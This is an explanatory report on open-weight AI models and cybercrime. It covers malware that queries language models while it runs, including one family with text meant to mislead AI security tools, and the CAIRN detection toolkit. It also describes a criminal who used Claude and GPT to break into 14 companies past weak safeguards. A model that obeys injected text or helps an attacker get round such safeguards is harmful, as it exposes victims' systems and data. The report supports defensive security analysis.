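Many attackers won't own hardware that can run open-weight models, so they would need to rent access from a hosting company. These companies could use many of the same safeguards as OpenAI or Anthropic, such as screening prompts and closing accounts, although an attacker can look for a host that doesn't use them.

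### Why defenders want open weights

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can analyse captured malware without sending patients' data to anyone, and nobody else can withdraw the model or change its behaviour during an investigation. AISI lists private hosting and stability among the benefits of open weights, along with lower costs and safety research that needs access to a model's internals.

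*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that commercial models refused to analyse live traces of an intrusion at Hugging Face, so the company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that open-weight models helped Hugging Face fend off an attack by OpenAI's models that summer, apparently the same incident. Verified access might also have solved the problem, but a company under attack can't always wait two days for approval.

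Open-weight models can also be good enough for defensive security work. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, cites tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 did well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $0.28 for each task it could reliably solve, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. These prices help small security teams that have to examine thousands of files, but they are also available to criminals.

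*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that there is little evidence about the wider economic benefits. The benefit to defenders is easier to see, and it grows when safeguards on hosted models block more legitimate work.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described five malware families with new AI features, including some that call a model while they run:

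| Family | What it does | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control, and contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Runs a decoy installer and asks Gemini to rewrite the malware's code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Acts as ransomware that uses a model to write scripts as it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information with commands from a model | Seen in operations |
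| QUIETVAULT | Steals programmers' access tokens and uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Seen in operations |

Three of the five malware programs had appeared in real operations, but that count overstates how common it was for malware to call a model. Of the three, only PROMPTSTEAL brought its own connection to an outside model. FRUITSHELL's AI feature targeted defenders' tools, and QUIETVAULT used whatever AI tools the victim had already installed, an approach that Oesch and colleagues had warned about a month earlier.

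APT28, a Russian government group, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. The malware got commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens. Anyone could have downloaded the model, but APT28 chose a hosted version, which a company could shut off.

PROMPTFLUX was much less advanced. Its author had disabled the part that was supposed to update the malware, and Google judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's network or device. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, then used what it had learned to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers.

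### How CAIRN looks for such malware

In September 2026 Cisco Talos released CAIRN, a free toolkit for finding malware that involves AI. This malware tends to contain telltale text, such as the address of a model service, an access key or a prompt (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). CAIRN searches for these traces in metadata that other tools have already extracted from a file, so an analyst doesn't have to download or run the malware.

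CAIRN then sorts what it finds into three tiers:

1. The file contains something related to AI, such as the address of a model service.
2. A combination of traces suggests that the program really uses AI for an attack.
3. The traces match a known malware family.

The lowest tier is weak evidence on its own, because thousands of legitimate programs contain the same addresses. Talos also counts malware that steals AI credentials or targets AI systems, so the number of files CAIRN finds will exceed the number that call a model. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Talos has tracked samples back to July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team reported PROMPTSTEAL under another name.

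Talos's first published find was CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Most such malware receives commands from a server that the attacker runs. CLOSEDQUORUM instead queries up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, to choose the next action from a short list, and carries out the action with the most votes. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, argues that this removes a limit on attackers, since a person has to sleep and can watch only a limited number of victims.

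It is unclear whether CLOSEDQUORUM has ever worked. Talos found no confirmed use against victims, although it linked the developer to posts on payment card fraud forums. The publicly distributed version contained dummy access keys, so Talos could not watch a complete run. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that the sample Talos analysed had no code for one of the actions on the list.

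Malware that takes its orders from a model also gives defenders more opportunities, because it can fail in ways that malware directed by a person doesn't. The model may refuse, reach a usage limit or return an answer that the program can't read, all of which Fetterman counts as weaknesses of the design. The model may also make bad choices.

### Cutting off the calls

A provider can revoke the access key that the malware uses. If every copy contains the same key, revoking it cuts them all off from that provider at once. The provider's records may also show which internet addresses used the key, and so which organisations to warn. If the key was stolen, the provider also has to tell its owner, whose own software will stop working until they replace the key.

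If malware carries keys for several providers, every provider has to revoke its key to cut off the malware's access. Suppose each of four providers independently has a 50% chance of having done so. The chance that at least one key still works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Sharing the details of a captured sample makes revocation more likely because the other three providers then know what to look for. Revocation doesn't help when the malware uses a model on the victim's own machine.

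Network owners can act without waiting for a provider. Field Effect's *Google Threat Intelligence Group reports on adversaries weaponizing AI tools* (2025) advises organisations to monitor calls to AI services, restrict access to tokens and keep the protection on their computers up to date. A hospital could allow calls to model services only from the computers that need them and send those calls through a gateway that logs them. This would block calls from a computer that controls an X-ray scanner, for example, because it has no need for those services.

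Blocking the addresses of model services works less well on a programmer's computer, where calls to them are normal. Talos recommends looking at combinations of behaviour instead. Many programs contact one model service, but far fewer contact several and also try to read the passwords stored in Windows memory. A rule that requires both behaviours should raise fewer false alarms than a rule that requires only one.

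### Stopping malware on its way to victims

Email filters, app stores and security software can stop malware without knowing who or what wrote it. An email filter can check whether a message comes from the claimed sender, block risky types of attachment and open the rest in a sandbox. A model can help a criminal write a more convincing message, but the attachment still has to do something harmful when opened.

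Programmers download ready-made components from sites called package registries. An attacker who gets a trusted publisher's access token can put malware into a component that many companies install automatically. The QUIETVAULT malware steals tokens for GitHub and for NPM, a large registry of JavaScript components, so one programmer's infected computer could expose many other people. Registries can require stronger logins, scan new versions before people install them and revoke tokens that appear in public. QUIETVAULT also uploads what it steals to public pages on GitHub, which gives GitHub a chance to find and remove those pages.

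App stores can check who publishes an app. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), Google planned to require verified developer accounts for Android apps on Google Play and six other stores from September 2026, and to extend the rule worldwide in 2027. This could slow fraud that now involves hundreds of machine-made apps, because a new legal identity is harder to produce than an app that a model can write in minutes.

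Police can also take down servers and clean websites that spread malware. In June 2026 Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, took down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that offered website visitors fake software updates. Dutch police cleaned 14,971 websites that criminals had been using to distribute the malware.

Such disruptions are often temporary. Uren lists three earlier targets of the campaign that came back: SystemBC within three months, Bumblebee in about five and DanaBot within six. He still considers the work worthwhile, because criminals have to spend time and money rebuilding and become more suspicious of one another. Models could help them rebuild faster, though they won't restore a reputation among customers.

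### Whether AI-written malware escapes detection

The laboratory study of PowerShell malware found that models can change how a script looks without changing what it does. Such changes should be much less effective at evading security software that monitors behaviour, because ransomware still has to encrypt files and a password stealer still has to read passwords.

Unit 42 found no AI-linked malware sample in the field that required a new method of detection. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* concludes that AI speeds up familiar work and has not produced a new class of unstoppable malware. Arctic Wolf, a security company, found AI-written samples that don't run at all, though it thinks attackers learn from these failures and revise the code until it works. All three companies sell protection and know only about the malware they found.

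Lindsay Kaye said in an interview with Zorz that attackers have long used tools that disguise code, and that analysts can't easily tell whether a person or a model designed a particular disguise. A comparison of detection rates for "AI-written" and "human-written" malware would therefore rely on unreliable labels. A better experiment would take malware of known origin, have a model rewrite it in a sealed laboratory, and count how many of the rewritten versions several security products catch before and after the malware runs.

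### Do open models make safeguards pointless?

Uren argued in June 2026 that making Claude or GPT refuse criminals is futile if they can download a capable model with weak safeguards. He calls the attempt to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing computers instead.

Uren's main example is a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS, a research group that obtained the man's working files, judged that the models supplied much of the skill he lacked. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus nine, and none of the flags stopped him for long. Uren thinks someone like him could now get the same results from an open-weight model on his own computer.

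This case shows that the safeguards of the time failed, but it is weaker evidence that better ones would be useless. He used commercial models even though others were free to download. So did the attackers in Anthropic's September report who stole customers' keys to use Claude. Criminals evidently find commercial models worth some trouble, perhaps because they are more capable or easier to use. Arctic Wolf found traces of DeepSeek's models in many AI-written samples, including citation markers from web searches. The markers suggest that some people used DeepSeek's online service rather than a private copy, in which case DeepSeek could have screened their requests.

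The benefit of a safeguard depends on how many blocked attackers switch to another model and how much worse that model is. Suppose that 30 of 100 attackers would succeed with a hosted model:

| What the 100 blocked attackers do | Successful attacks | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All switch to an equally good open model | 30 | 0 |
| All switch to a weaker model, with which 20% succeed | 20 | 10 |
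| 70 switch to the weaker model and 30 give up | 14 | 16 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. For conventional ransomware, the real figures may be close to the first row among people who can run an open model. The task doesn't need a leading model, and open models have weaker safeguards, as Scale AI's comparison also found. The argument is much less convincing for attacks that only the best closed models can carry out. Even in the first row, attackers who try a hosted model first may reveal their accounts, targets and tools to a provider that can warn the victims.

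Uren's proposal to improve security is sensible, but it doesn't require giving up on safeguards. Organisations need time to improve their security, and safeguards on the strongest models can give them some of that time.

### How much time the gap gives defenders

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyber tasks. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models, and Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, did the same for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how models find and repair software flaws, combines results from several benchmarks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) is the newest comparison.

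| Source | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *SoK* | Several, on benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 to the open weights |

The estimates use different tests, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, but open models have kept improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network, but *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did.

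GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one will match it between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection from a few models, and a developer could also decide not to publish its weights.

Defenders can't spend their whole lead looking for flaws, because someone must then fix each flaw and users must install the fix. If finding, fixing and installing take one, two and three months, a five-month lead leaves users exposed for a month even if the search starts on the first day. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on six recent Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The computing for one attack cost $1,000. Because a published fix can help attackers before it protects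 anyone, the most useful thing many software companies could do with the lead is deliver fixes faster.

People disagree about how bad it will be when the lead runs out. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos with open weights in April, noting that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible change. Then a wave of critical vulnerabilities came to light in October. Lambert largely stands by his view but writes that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may understate the expense and hard work ahead.

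The October disclosures don't settle the matter, because the count includes flaws that defenders found and reported as well as flaws that criminals exploited, and closed models may have found many of them. Lambert also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious page. Better evidence would be the number of successful intrusions in which investigators recover logs from an open-weight model, compared with the number in which they recover logs from a hosted one.
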